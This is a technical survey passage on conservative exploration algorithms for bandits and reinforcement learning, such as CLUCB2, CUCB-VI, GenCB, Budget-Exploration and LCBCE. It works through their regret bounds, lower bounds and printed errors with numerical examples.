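| New choice of action only | 12% |
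| Both | more than 51% |

In the least favourable case of a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, the new choice of action accounted for the whole 38% improvement, and the new margin added nothing. Averaged over all the linear problems, both changes helped.

A third experiment used the Jester dataset of joke ratings. Garcelon and colleagues kept 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke by 35 features. The learner had to find out which jokes a new user liked, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB over 100,000 rounds. The rewards came from a linear model fitted to the ratings, with added noise, so the preferences were realistic but the algorithm's linear assumption was guaranteed to be correct.

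### Checking the constraint at intervals

Garcelon and colleagues also consider a constraint that must hold only every M rounds, since a manager might look at the figures only once a week. Their algorithm lets the learner act if the baseline could still make up any shortfall before the next check.

In the five-armed bandit, each round of playing the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. If the first check comes after 1,000 rounds, the learner can explore freely for 100 of them. Even if it earned nothing in those 100 rounds, it would be 45 short, and playing the baseline for the other 900 would make up exactly that amount.

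If M is large enough, the extra regret in the bound disappears. With four features and the values used above for CLUCB, this requires more than 20 million rounds between checks. In simulations with 20,000 rounds, longer intervals already brought the regret closer to that of ordinary UCB. A small difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the test still relies on cautious estimates.

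The method works with irregular checks if the operator knows the shortest possible interval between checks or the probability distribution of the intervals. If a check can come at any time, the learner must satisfy the original constraint in every round.

### Certifying a policy that has never run

Reinforcement learning has far more policies than a learner can try. With 12 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹²⁰ deterministic policies. But different policies often take the same action in the same state, so data from one policy can help evaluate another. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses this overlap to certify policies before running them.

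For episodes of fixed length, they wrap UCB-VI, an algorithm that estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state and action. To find a promising policy, UCB-VI adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated rewards. The conservative version, CUCB-VI, subtracts this margin to get a certificate. It starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards, using the formula

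lower value = estimated reward − margin + expected lower value at the next step

For example, suppose a treatment takes two visits and a policy specifies the drug at each. At the second visit, the drug has an estimated reward of 0.7 if the patient is well and 0.3 if the patient is ill, each with a margin of 0.1. The lower values are 0.6 and 0.2. At the first visit, the estimated reward is 0.5 with a margin of 0.15, and the patient has an estimated 80% chance of being well at the second. The certificate for the whole policy is then

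0.5 − 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.87

compared with a plain estimate of 1.12. No patient needs to have received this combination of drugs. It is enough that the learner has observed each drug in the relevant states.

The test adds up the certificates of all exploratory policies, including the proposed one, and the known value of the baseline episodes. Unlike Conservative UCB, CUCB-VI does not update old certificates when new data arrive. After K episodes, the number of baseline episodes is at most

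(16H³L + (200H⁵S²A + 128H⁵SA)L²) / (4αr(αr + Δ)), with L = log(3KHSA/δ)

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. Here r is the baseline's lowest value from any starting state, and Δ is its smallest gap. Each baseline episode adds at most the largest gap to the regret, on top of UCB-VI's own regret of order √(H³SAK). The added regret grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of episodes, but for 12 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, H⁵S²A alone is 57.6 million.

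Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCB-VI on a 3×4 grid where the learner had to reach a goal without falling into a pit. With α = 0.05, ordinary UCB-VI broke the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes. The experiment lasted about 3,000 episodes, far too few for the theoretical limit on baseline episodes to be informative.

### When the process never restarts

A warehouse does not return to its initial stock every ten days. If an exploratory policy has emptied the shelves, switching back to the baseline may not add to the budget immediately, because the baseline, if used from the start, would never have let the stock run out. In a bandit, by contrast, a baseline round always adds the same amount.

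Garcelon and colleagues handle this case with CUCRL2, which wraps UCRL2 and aims for a high average reward over an unlimited time. UCRL2 runs each policy for a phase of many steps. To certify a policy, CUCRL2 finds its lowest long-run average reward under any transition probabilities and rewards that fit the data, multiplies this by the length of the phase, and subtracts an allowance for a bad starting state. Because the length of a UCRL2 phase isn't known in advance, CUCRL2 also lets each phase last at most one step longer than the previous one.

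The constraint costs more here. The number of baseline steps can grow with the square root of the total number of steps T. Ignoring logarithms and the allowance for the baseline's own starting state, it is at most of order

(D + Υ)√(SAT)/(αg) + S²A(D + Υ)²/(αg)²

where g is the baseline's average reward. The diameter D is the expected time needed to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states and the fastest policy. Υ is the same for the slowest policy, so it can be much larger. The total regret is still of order √T, as for UCRL2 alone.

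The proof requires Υ to be finite, which means every policy must eventually reach every state. The inventory problem in the paper's experiment does not satisfy this condition, because a manager who never orders will run out of stock and stay out of stock.

In that experiment, the warehouse held up to six items, and the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint in 70,000 steps, while UCRL2 broke it often in the first 15,000. To get better estimates, CUCRL2 re-evaluated old policies with new data, which its proof does not cover. Another experiment used a maintenance problem with 121 states and α = 0.001. UCRL2 violated the constraint 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 again had no violations.

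### Choosing several items at once

Many websites recommend a list of items. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, limit the risk by testing one item at a time. Their algorithm keeps a trusted list and a list of the items with the highest upper bounds, and pairs each item on one with an item on the other. It then shows the trusted list several times, each time replacing a different item with its partner. With five films, a visitor always sees four from the trusted list and one that may be risky. A new film joins the trusted list only if its lower bound is high enough to displace a film from the original baseline. This limits the risk in every round without relying on reward saved from earlier rounds, but it works only if the result of each swap is a permitted choice.

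*Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2019) extended the budget method to sets of items with known features. According to Du and colleagues, the added regret in its bound grew logarithmically with the horizon. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studied lists that a user reads until a stopping condition is met. It proved an added regret that does not grow with the horizon and, as a by-product, improved the bound for ordinary sets of items.

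### GenCB: a constraint on the reward received

With GenCB, Du and colleagues tried to avoid writing a new algorithm for each problem. GenCB uses the same test on received rewards as Wu and colleagues' safe-playing strategy. Du and colleagues added an analysis for random rewards and applied it to ordinary arms, linear bandits and sets of items.

Suppose the base learner's expected regret after m of its own rounds is at most B(m). The proof again looks at the last baseline round, τ, and finds that, on average over runs,

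αμ₀N < −(αμ₀ + Δ₀)m + B(m) + F√(m · log τ) + 2

Here N and m are the expected numbers of baseline and exploratory rounds up to that point, and F√(m · log τ) allows for bad luck in the rewards. Time enters the formula only through log τ, and τ is the total of the baseline and exploratory rounds, so the horizon n never appears. The right-hand side grows only with the logarithm of N, so the left-hand side would exceed it if N were very large. N therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the learner runs.

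Conservative UCB and CLUCB need δ to limit the probability of violating the constraint. GenCB cannot violate it, so δ appears only in the proof, and Du and colleagues can set it to 1/τ.

The general proof may have a gap. It assumes a bound on the base learner's average regret after a fixed number of rounds, but the last baseline round comes at a random time, which tends to be later in runs where the base learner does badly. Wu and colleagues avoided this by requiring a bound that holds in all rounds at once with high probability. Du and colleagues do, however, give separate proofs for their three applications.

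For ordinary arms, the added regret is of order

HΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀))

times a squared logarithm, where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the arms that are worse than the best one. This becomes very large if two arms are nearly equal. An arm only 0.001 worse than the best adds 1,000 to H.

Du and colleagues tested GenCB on bandits with up to 144 arms, with average rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 and a baseline that earned 0.7. They also tested it on linear bandits and sets of items with five to nine features. Over 50 runs per setting, GenCB had lower regret than Conservative UCB, CLUCB and the algorithm of Zhang, Li and Liu. Its extra regret over unconstrained algorithms levelled off, as the theory predicts. They did not compare it with CLUCB2, which also counts received rewards and had already beaten CLUCB by a wide margin.

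Du and colleagues also apply the idea to investors who dislike fluctuating returns. They score an arm by ρ times its average reward minus its variance, and require the learner's score to stay close to the baseline's. Their theorem requires ρ to be greater than 2/(αμ₀), which is 40 for the five-armed bandit. The theorem therefore covers only investors who care much more about returns than about variance. One of the three values of ρ in their experiments, 10, was too small for the theorem at every α they tried.

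### Received or expected reward?

Luck matters differently under the two kinds of constraint. Suppose the learner has explored for 1,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1, and δ is 0.01. Under a constraint on expected reward, CLUCB2 would subtract about 112 from the total it received, because some of that total may have been luck. In the five-armed bandit, it would take more than 2,200 baseline rounds to make up that amount. Under a constraint on the reward actually received, GenCB subtracts nothing. It may therefore play more bad arms after a lucky streak, but after an unlucky streak it has to return to the baseline even if its choices were good.

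Measuring received reward suits a company that needs cash, such as the indebted start-up in Du and colleagues' example, which cannot risk missing its minimum earnings. Measuring expected reward makes more sense for judging whether the learner chose well.

GenCB's guarantee also requires the baseline's reward in every round to be at least a known minimum above zero. A bank deposit with fixed interest meets this condition, but a web page does not if each round is one visitor, because a visitor may not click. Zonlex could count a whole day's clicks as one round, but it would still need a guaranteed daily minimum.

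Garcelon and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning. They point out that comparing the learner's random rewards with the baseline's would require a slack of order √t after t steps to allow for bad luck. Averaging over all the ways learning could have gone is also impractical, because the operator sees only one run. They therefore compare the expected rewards of the policies the learner actually chose with those of the baseline.

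### Missing lower bounds

Researchers did not know how much of the added regret was unavoidable. In their comparison of existing results, Du and colleagues list only one lower bound, proved by Wu and colleagues for multi-armed bandits. They note that it also applies to constraints on received reward. For linear bandits, it was unclear whether any algorithm could manage with fewer than order d²/(αr(αr + Δ)) baseline rounds.

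The bound for episodic reinforcement learning looked even less certain to be tight. In the linear case, the factor d² is the square of the base learner's regret constant. For UCB-VI that square is H³SA, but the bound on the number of baseline episodes contains H⁵S²A, which is 1,200 times as large with 12 states and 10 steps per episode. Either satisfying the constraint takes many more baseline episodes in reinforcement learning, or the analysis was far from tight. For processes that never restart, Garcelon and colleagues left open whether a conservative learner has to depend on Υ, the travel time of the slowest policy.

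## 2021: how much budget a learner needs, and why none can need less

The proofs for Conservative UCB, CLUCB and GenCB share one calculation, which shows that the surplus from good policies eventually exceeds the losses from mistakes and uncertainty. Yang and colleagues did this calculation once for every base learner with a regret bound of C√n. They released the paper in June 2021 as *A Unified Framework for Conservative Exploration*, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, published it in 2022 under its present title. Three of the eight authors, Garcelon, Lazaric and Pirotta, had already worked on CLUCB2 and CUCB-VI.

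The calculation also works in reverse. If every ordinary learner must lose a certain amount of reward on some problem, then every conservative learner must play the baseline a certain number of times on that problem. Yang and colleagues used this to prove several of the missing lower bounds.

### The budget that exploration requires

The budget Zₜ is the surplus that a learner has. Yang and colleagues use the same word for the surplus that a learner needs. Let π₁, π₂, … be the policies in the learner's exploratory rounds, leaving out any baseline rounds in between. After n exploratory rounds, the shortfall against the required reward is

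[(1 − α)V₀ − V(π₁)] + … + [(1 − α)V₀ − V(πₙ)]

The required budget B, which is Definition 1 in the paper, is the largest value that this running total reaches at any n.

Suppose a learner in the five-armed bandit tries two of the 0.4 arms and then the best arm. The constraint requires 0.45 a round, so the cumulative shortfall is 0.05, then 0.10, then −0.05. The required budget is the largest of these, 0.10, which two baseline rounds cover. If the best arm came first, the shortfall would be −0.15, then −0.10, then −0.05, and the learner would need no baseline rounds.

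Each baseline round adds αV₀ to the surplus, so a learner that plays all its baseline rounds first needs B/(αV₀) of them and no more. Spreading them out does not reduce the number, because the learner must still have played that many by the time the shortfall is largest.

### Why the shortfall peaks

The learner cannot compute B directly, because it does not know the true values of the policies. But a regret bound limits B without them. The best policy earns V₀ + Δ₀, so the shortfall of a single exploratory round is

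(1 − α)V₀ − V(π) = (regret of π) − (αV₀ + Δ₀)

The last term is what one round of the best policy adds to the surplus, 0.15 in the running example. If the base learner's regret after n of its own rounds is at most C√n, then

shortfall after n exploratory rounds ≤ C√n − (αV₀ + Δ₀) · n

As a function of √n, the right-hand side is a parabola that opens downwards. It peaks at

n = C² / (4(αV₀ + Δ₀)²)

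where its value is

C² / (4(αV₀ + Δ₀))

After four times as many rounds it is back at zero. The horizon appears in neither formula. With C = 4, the running example gives these figures:

| Exploratory rounds n | Largest possible regret, 4√n | Credit of 0.15 per round | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| 178 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 400 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
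| 711 | 106.7 | 106.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,500 | −1,100 |

The first row is too pessimistic, because an exploratory round can fall short by at most 0.45, and ten of them by at most 4.5. At the peak, this limit no longer helps. After 10,000 exploratory rounds, the base learner may have earned 400 less than the best arm would have, but it has earned at least 1,100 more than the constraint requires.

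Wu and colleagues used the same parabola in 2016, but for one arm at a time. Yang and colleagues apply it to the total regret, so their version also covers base learners that share data between policies and have no separate count for each arm.

### Saving once

The algorithm, Budget-Exploration, plays the baseline until the surplus reaches the required budget, then switches permanently to the base learner. In the running example, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus, so reaching the required budget of 26.7 takes 534 rounds. These rounds add 53 to the regret, whether the algorithm runs for 10,000 rounds or a million.

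BudgetFirst, by contrast, builds up enough budget to cover the base learner's regret over the whole horizon. Nearly all of that budget is for losses that the base learner will already have offset by beating the baseline in earlier rounds.

| Strategy and setting | Surplus saved | Baseline rounds | Regret from those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-Exploration, running example | 26.7 | 534 | 53 |
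| Same, but the operator assumes Δ₀ = 0 | 80 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Same, but α = 0.05 | 32 | 1,280 | 128 |
| Same, but the best arm earns 1 | 7.3 | 146 | 73 |
| BudgetFirst, horizon of 10,000 | 400 | 8,000 | 800 |
| BudgetFirst, horizon of 1 million | 4,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |

In Theorem 2, Yang and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the total regret over a horizon of T rounds is at most of order

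C√T + C²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

ignoring logarithms. In the running example the first term is 400 after 10,000 rounds, so the baseline rounds increase the regret by about 13%. After a million rounds, they increase it by about 1.3%.

The base learner's regret bound has to hold after every round, because the risk of falling below the baseline comes early. An algorithm tuned for a million rounds might meet its bound at the end and still lose more than 53 in its first 178 rounds. Budget-Exploration would not detect or correct this, because it doesn't use the rewards and never returns to the baseline.

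The paper's version saves C²/(αV₀ + Δ₀), without the 4 in the denominator. Saving that much takes 2,134 baseline rounds in the running example. Leaving out the 4 has the same effect as doubling C, so this version stays safe if the true C is up to twice the operator's figure.

The proof in the appendix gives a different number of baseline rounds, of order C/(αV₀ + Δ₀), which omits the square on C and the division by αV₀. With this number, a learner in the running example would play the baseline 27 times and save a budget of 1.35 instead of 26.7. The proof also counts a full unit of regret for each baseline round, whereas the theorem correctly counts Δ₀.

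Two more slips affect the appendix's comparison with BudgetFirst. One formula inverts a fraction and so puts the largest shortfall at about (αV₀ + Δ₀)²/K exploratory rounds, which is less than a hundredth of a round in the running example. Another misstates BudgetFirst's condition by requiring that, before exploration can start, the surplus cover (1 − α)V₀ for every round up to the horizon. For a horizon of 10,000, this would mean 9,800 baseline rounds instead of 8,000.

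### What the operator has to know

Budget-Exploration takes the baseline gap Δ₀ as an input, and an operator who has not found the best policy yet can hardly know how good it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a restrictive assumption. For safety alone, the operator can set Δ₀ to zero, which only makes the estimate of the required budget larger. The number of baseline rounds becomes

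C² / (4(αV₀)²)

and still does not depend on the horizon. In the running example it rises from 534 to 1,600.

Assuming a gap of zero multiplies the number of baseline rounds by 1 + Δ₀/(αV₀). This makes little difference if the baseline is almost as good as the best policy. But if the best arm earns 1, the learner plays 1,600 baseline rounds when 146 would be enough, which adds 800 to its regret instead of 73.

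Any value no larger than the true gap is safe, but an overestimate can leave the base learner with too little budget. In the running example, an operator who believed the gap was 0.3 would save only 11.4, less than half of what the base learner might need.

A smaller α mainly makes saving slower. When α drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the required budget rises only from 26.7 to 32, but the amount each baseline round adds falls from 0.05 to 0.025. At α = 0.01, the required budget is 38, and saving it takes about 7,600 rounds.

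A worse baseline means fewer baseline rounds, because the best policy adds more to the surplus per round. Each baseline round loses more, but the total regret from these rounds stays below C²/(4αV₀), which is 80 in the running example, however large the gap.

### How far the horizon drops out

These calculations treat C as a constant, but most regret bounds also contain a logarithm. Yang and colleagues cite a bound for UCB of 8√(KT log T) plus a small term that does not grow with T. For five arms, C is therefore 54 at a horizon of 10,000 and 66 at a horizon of a million. The required budget depends on C², so it is 50% larger at the longer horizon.

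With these proven constants, Budget-Exploration needs about 98,000 baseline rounds for a horizon of 10,000, so it would never explore. For a horizon of a million it needs about 147,000. BudgetFirst would need 1.3 million and would not start exploring at either horizon. The value C = 4 is therefore a guess at how a good algorithm behaves, and an operator who relied on it would have no proof that the constraint holds.

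If the base learner does not know the horizon, its bound may contain the logarithm of the number of rounds it has played so far, in which case the shortfall's peak does not depend on the horizon. The peak does depend on the horizon if the operator tunes the base learner to it or lowers δ for longer runs.

The regret added by GenCB, the wrapper from Du and colleagues, also need not grow with the horizon, but GenCB may switch back and forth many times. Budget-Exploration switches only once, and its regret is still of the same order as the best possible if the base learner has a suitable bound.

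### From an ordinary lower bound to a conservative one

A regret bound of C√n shows that a budget of C²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)) is enough. It doesn't show that the learner needs that much, although the paper at one point calls this the least the base learner requires. To prove that a certain budget is necessary, Yang and colleagues start from a lower bound on regret.

Researchers have proved such bounds for many problems without a constraint. For a bandit with K arms, for example, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least ξ√n after n rounds on some bandit, where ξ is of order √K. The bandit may be a different one for each algorithm and each n. Theorem 1 turns any bound of this form into one for conservative learners. If the horizon T is long enough, every conservative learner has a regret of at least order

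max{ ξ√T, ξ²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) }

on some problem.

The first term is just the ordinary lower bound, which also applies to conservative learners. To obtain the second, consider only the learner's exploratory rounds. They form an algorithm in their own right, so there is a problem on which its regret is at least ξ√n after

n = ξ² / (4(αV₀ + Δ₀)²)

exploratory rounds. This is the number at which the parabola peaks, with ξ in place of C.

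On that problem, the learner may play the baseline at least ξ²/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) times on average. It loses Δ₀ in each of these rounds, and these losses alone give the second term.

Otherwise, the learner plays the baseline less often than that, and a long enough horizon leaves room for at least n exploratory rounds. By then the shortfall is at least

ξ√n − (αV₀ + Δ₀) · n = ξ² / (4(αV₀ + Δ₀))

Only baseline rounds can cover this, and each adds αV₀, so the learner must have played at least ξ²/(4αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) of them. This is a quarter of the number in the other case, but the difference doesn't matter because the theorem is stated only up to constant factors.

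In the proof, the horizon has to be at least

ξ²/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) + ξ²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)²)

A condition like this is unavoidable because a learner that always plays the baseline satisfies the constraint and has regret TΔ₀, which is less than the second term of the bound if T is small.

The proof uses nothing specific to bandits, so substituting the values of ξ for linear bandits and Markov decision processes gives lower bounds for those settings too. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023), which restates the results, uses a single symbol, κ, for the loss that the constraint allows per episode. In the formulas above, α and V₀ likewise appear only as the product αV₀, so the formulas give the same result for giving up 10% of a baseline that earns 0.5 as for giving up 20% of one that earns 0.25, provided the gap is the same.

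Theorem 1's bound is the larger of two terms, not their sum, so it does not show that the constraint always adds to the ordinary regret. Ignoring constants, the second term is larger in the running example only for horizons between about 144ξ² and 178ξ². At α = 0.01 the range is much wider, from about 1,900ξ² to 36,000ξ². For longer horizons, the bound on total regret is the same as without the constraint.

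### The hardest bandit

In the hard problem, n exploratory rounds lose ξ√n in total. At the peak, this is 2(αV₀ + Δ₀) per round, or 0.3 in the running example. Since the best arm earns 0.6, the exploratory rounds earn about 0.3 on average. With many arms, the best one is played in few of these rounds, so the others must have means near 0.3.

A rough calculation shows why arms at this level are the hardest. Suppose rewards have variance 1, and a learner can tell two arms apart once the standard error of the difference between their averages is as small as the true difference. If the arms' means differ by ε, the learner needs 2/ε² trials of each. Every trial of a bad arm also falls short of the required 0.45.

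| Mean of a bad arm | Shortfall per trial | Trials to tell it from the best arm | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 22 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

An arm with a mean of 0.4 takes many trials to rule out, but each trial loses little reward. An arm that earns nothing loses more reward per trial, but the learner soon rules it out. Arms with a mean of 0.3 require the largest surplus.

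The five-armed bandit in Wu and colleagues' simulations is easier. If the learner tries each of the four non-baseline arms 50 times, the three 0.4 arms together earn 7.5 less than required and the best arm earns 7.5 more. The required budget is therefore close to zero if the learner alternates between the arms. A lower bound of this kind concerns the worst problem for each learner, and on other problems a learner may need far fewer baseline rounds.

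### Comparison with the 2016 lower bound

The lower bound of Wu and colleagues for bandits contains the term K/(αμ₀), up to a constant. The new bound has the same term multiplied by

Δ₀ / (αμ₀ + Δ₀)

Yang and colleagues say their theorem implies the old one, even though this factor is always below 1 and makes the new bound look weaker. Their reason is that the factor is above 0.9 in the bandits that the 2016 proof uses.

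This follows from Wu and colleagues' construction, though they do not state it as a condition. The construction places the best arm Δ₀ above the baseline and the other arms Δ₀ below it. When α is small enough for the term K/(αμ₀) to matter, they choose Δ₀ = K/(4αμ₀T), and the horizon T is less than K/((16e + 8)α²μ₀²). Δ₀ is therefore at least about 13αμ₀.

In the running example, the baseline is 0.5 and α = 0.1, so αμ₀ is 0.05. The best arm would have to beat the baseline by 0.64 and earn 1.14, which is above the maximum of 1. The 2016 term K/(αμ₀) therefore gives no information about this baseline and α at any horizon. The new bound covers smaller gaps, such as the example's gap of 0.1.

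The factor of 13 also explains why a symmetric construction was good enough in 2016. That construction puts the best arm 2Δ₀ above the others, while the hardest distance is 2(αμ₀ + Δ₀). The two distances are almost equal if Δ₀ is much larger than αμ₀. In the running example, the symmetric construction would put the other arms at 0.4 instead of 0.3.

As the gap between the best arm and the baseline approaches zero, so does the new bound. The learner may still need many baseline rounds, but each one loses almost nothing. With a gap of 0.001 and the other values of the running example, Budget-Exploration plays the baseline 1,569 times and loses only 1.6 by doing so. Kazerouni and colleagues had noted the same effect in their upper bound for CLUCB. The 2016 bound is consistent with this because it holds for a worst-case choice of the other arms, which includes the size of the gap.

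### What the lower-bound proof leaves out

The ordinary lower bound guarantees that a hard problem exists, but not that its best policy earns exactly V₀ + Δ₀. If that policy were only as good as the baseline, the gap would be zero and the second term would vanish. A bound for a particular gap therefore requires hard problems with that gap.

Raising or lowering all of a bandit's means by the same amount leaves the problem equally hard if the noise stays the same, but the means must remain between 0 and 1. In the hardest bandit, the other arms earn about (1 − 2α)V₀ − Δ₀, which is negative if the gap Δ₀ exceeds (1 − 2α)V₀, or 0.4 in the running example. If the best arm earned 1, the others would need a mean of −0.1. Setting their means to 0 instead makes the problem almost as hard, so the bound still holds with a slightly smaller constant.

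The formula overstates the required budget when the baseline is very poor, because an exploratory round can never fall short by more than (1 − α)V₀. If the baseline earns 0.001 and the best arm earns 1, the overstatement is a factor of more than 250 in the rough count above. Wu and colleagues require μ₀ to be large enough to keep the means of their hard bandits within the permitted range, but Yang and colleagues' theorem has no such condition.

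The proof also needs the learner to explore for long enough. A learner that never explores has no shortfall, but over a long horizon it plays the baseline so often that the first case applies. Learners that explore in some runs but stop early in others, perhaps just when they are doing badly, are harder to handle. The horizon condition ensures enough exploratory rounds on average, but the proof treats their number as the same in every run. A longer horizon would fix this gap, because a run that stops exploring early plays the baseline in every remaining round.

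Theorem 1 assumes a lower bound on regret that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but its proof uses expected values. For small δ, no such lower bound can exist for bandits, because a learner that picks one of K arms at random and stays with it has no regret with probability at least 1/K. The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about expected regret.

The constants also limit the result. For bandits, Yang and colleagues quote ξ = √(K − 1)/27, from a bound that holds only after at least K − 1 rounds. The proof applies this bound at the round where the shortfall peaks, which is late enough only if αV₀ + Δ₀ is at most 1/54, or about 0.019. In the running example the sum is 0.15, and the peak would come after less than a tenth of a round. The rough count suggests that a better constant would cover such cases, but the printed proof does not. Even where the proof applies, the proven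 upper and lower limits on the number of baseline rounds can differ by a factor of more than 500,000, as they do with five arms and a horizon of 10,000. Budget-Exploration is optimal only in how its regret depends on K, α, V₀ and Δ₀.

Finally, the proof requires that baseline rounds give the learner no information about the other policies, because it treats the exploratory rounds as an algorithm that learns only from its own data. This holds in a bandit with separate arms and a known μ₀. But if a visitor's click on the existing ad is also evidence about similar ads, a learner can use its baseline rounds to make better choices later, and its exploratory rounds may lose less than ξ√n.

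Yang and colleagues set up each problem so that playing the baseline teaches the learner nothing about the alternatives. In their linear bandits, the baseline's reward does not depend on the unknown weights. In their Markov decision processes, choosing the baseline gives a fixed reward and ends the episode at once, so the learner sees no states or transitions. The upper bounds hold without this restriction because Budget-Exploration ignores what happens in the baseline rounds. The lower bounds, however, may not hold in a hospital or warehouse where the existing policy produces useful data every day.

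## Certifying exploration when the baseline gap is unknown

Budget-Exploration sets the amount to save before exploring, so the operator has to supply the baseline gap Δ₀ or assume it is zero. A second algorithm from Yang and colleagues, Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration (LCBCE), uses the base learner's data instead. In each round, it calculates how far exploration may have fallen short so far and plays the baseline only while its savings do not cover that amount.

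### How LCBCE decides

LCBCE needs the baseline's value V₀, the conservative level α and a base learner that supplies certificates. Suppose there have been N baseline rounds and m exploratory rounds so far. The next round then goes as follows:

1. The base learner proposes a policy. It gives a certificate for this policy and an up-to-date certificate for each policy it has already played.
2. The wrapper adds up these m + 1 certificates and subtracts the sum from (m + 1)(1 − α)V₀, which is what the constraint requires of m + 1 rounds. The result is the certified shortfall.
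3. The wrapper compares the certified shortfall with αV₀N, the savings from the baseline rounds.
4. If the savings are large enough, the proposed policy runs and the base learner learns from the result. Otherwise the baseline runs, and the proposal waits.

Suppose that in the five-armed bandit the wrapper has played 500 baseline rounds, which saved 25. It has also played 100 exploratory rounds, whose certificates add up to 26, and the next proposal has a certificate of 0.26. The constraint requires 45.45 from the 101 exploratory rounds, counting the proposal, so the certified shortfall is 45.45 − 26.26 = 19.19. This is less than the 25 saved, so the proposal runs.

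If all certificates are valid, the exploratory policies earn at least the sum of their certificates, and the savings make up the rest of the reward the constraint requires. The constraint therefore holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither LCBCE nor this argument uses the regret constant C, and a base learner with a larger C only leads to more baseline rounds. Under Budget-Exploration, by contrast, an operator who underestimates C may break the constraint.

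With UCB as the base learner, LCBCE is almost the same algorithm as Conservative UCB from 2016, with the same confidence intervals. With linear UCB, it uses CLUCB's lower bound on the total reward of all exploratory actions. The paper's appendix describes this as a bound for the proposed action alone, but adding it to the earlier certificates would count the past rounds twice. The new part is mainly the analysis, which covers any base learner with suitable certificates.

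### Theorem 3 and its second condition

In Theorem 3, Yang and colleagues assume, as before, that the base learner's regret after n of its own rounds is at most C√n. They add a condition on the slack, which is the difference between what a policy really earns and its certificate. The total slack over n exploratory rounds must also be at most C√n, ignoring logarithms. The regret of LCBCE over T rounds is then at most of order

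C√T + C²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

with high probability. This is the same order as for Budget-Exploration, although LCBCE doesn't know the gap.

The theorem as printed bounds the slack by the square root of the horizon T. This bound would be too weak, because a slack of C√T early on could make the number of baseline rounds grow with T. The proof uses the number of exploratory rounds instead of T, as the result requires.

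The theorem also leaves out constants, and here they make a noticeable difference. The certified shortfall of a single exploratory round is

(1 − α)V₀ − certificate = regret + slack − (αV₀ + Δ₀)

Over n exploratory rounds, the regret and the slack can each reach C√n, so the certified shortfall is at most

2C√n − (αV₀ + Δ₀) · n

This is the earlier parabola with 2C in place of C. Its peak is four times as high, at C²/(αV₀ + Δ₀). In the last baseline round the savings were still below the certified shortfall, so the number of baseline rounds is at most about

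C² / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

In the running example with C = 4, this is 2,133 rounds instead of 534. The table compares this limit with the two versions of Budget-Exploration, for the usual gap and for a best arm that earns 1.

| Wrapper | Baseline rounds, gap 0.1 | Regret from them | Baseline rounds, gap 0.5 | Regret from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-Exploration, true gap | 534 | 53 | 146 | 73 |
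| Budget-Exploration, gap assumed zero | 1,600 | 160 | 1,600 | 800 |
| LCBCE, at most | 2,133 | 213 | 582 | 291 |

At a gap of 0.1, the limit for LCBCE is higher than the number of rounds an operator would play by assuming a gap of zero. Its limit is lower only if Δ₀ is more than 3αV₀, which is 0.15 in this example. But Budget-Exploration always plays its full number of baseline rounds, whereas LCBCE may need far fewer on an easy problem. An operator who assumes a gap of zero must also know C.

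The figure of 2,133 assumes that the slack is no larger than the regret, but real certificates may be much looser. With the simple intervals from 2016, an arm's certificate after s trials can lie up to 2√(ψ/s) below its true mean, where ψ is about 76 for a horizon of 10,000 and δ = 1/10,000. The total slack over the four non-baseline arms can therefore reach about 35√n. Adding this to a regret of 4√n gives a limit of about 50,000 baseline rounds.

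### The printed test

Write Λ for the sum of the m + 1 certificates and B for the savings. Algorithm 2, as printed in the paper, plays the baseline when

Λ − (m + 1)αV₀ < B

The text beside it describes a different rule, under which the wrapper explores only if the savings cover the certified shortfall. This means playing the baseline when

Λ + B < (m + 1)(1 − α)V₀

In the March 2022 version, which bears the ICLR publication notice, the test has the savings on the wrong side and α where 1 − α should be.

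Read literally, the test can make the algorithm play the baseline forever. In the running example, the first proposal has a certificate of zero, so the left-hand side is −0.05. This is less than the initial savings of zero, so the algorithm plays the baseline. The savings rise to 0.05, but the base learner has no new data, so the left-hand side stays at −0.05. Each further baseline round makes the test harder to pass. After 10,000 rounds, the algorithm has played only the baseline and lost 1,000.

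The same thing happens whenever the test fails later. In the example with 500 baseline rounds, the left-hand side is 26.26 − 5.05 = 21.21, which is below the savings of 25. Waiting can only widen the difference.

The printed test is too lenient before its first failure. If the first proposal has a certificate of 0.06, it passes with no savings, because 0.06 − 0.05 is positive. The policy may earn only 0.06, while the constraint requires 0.45.

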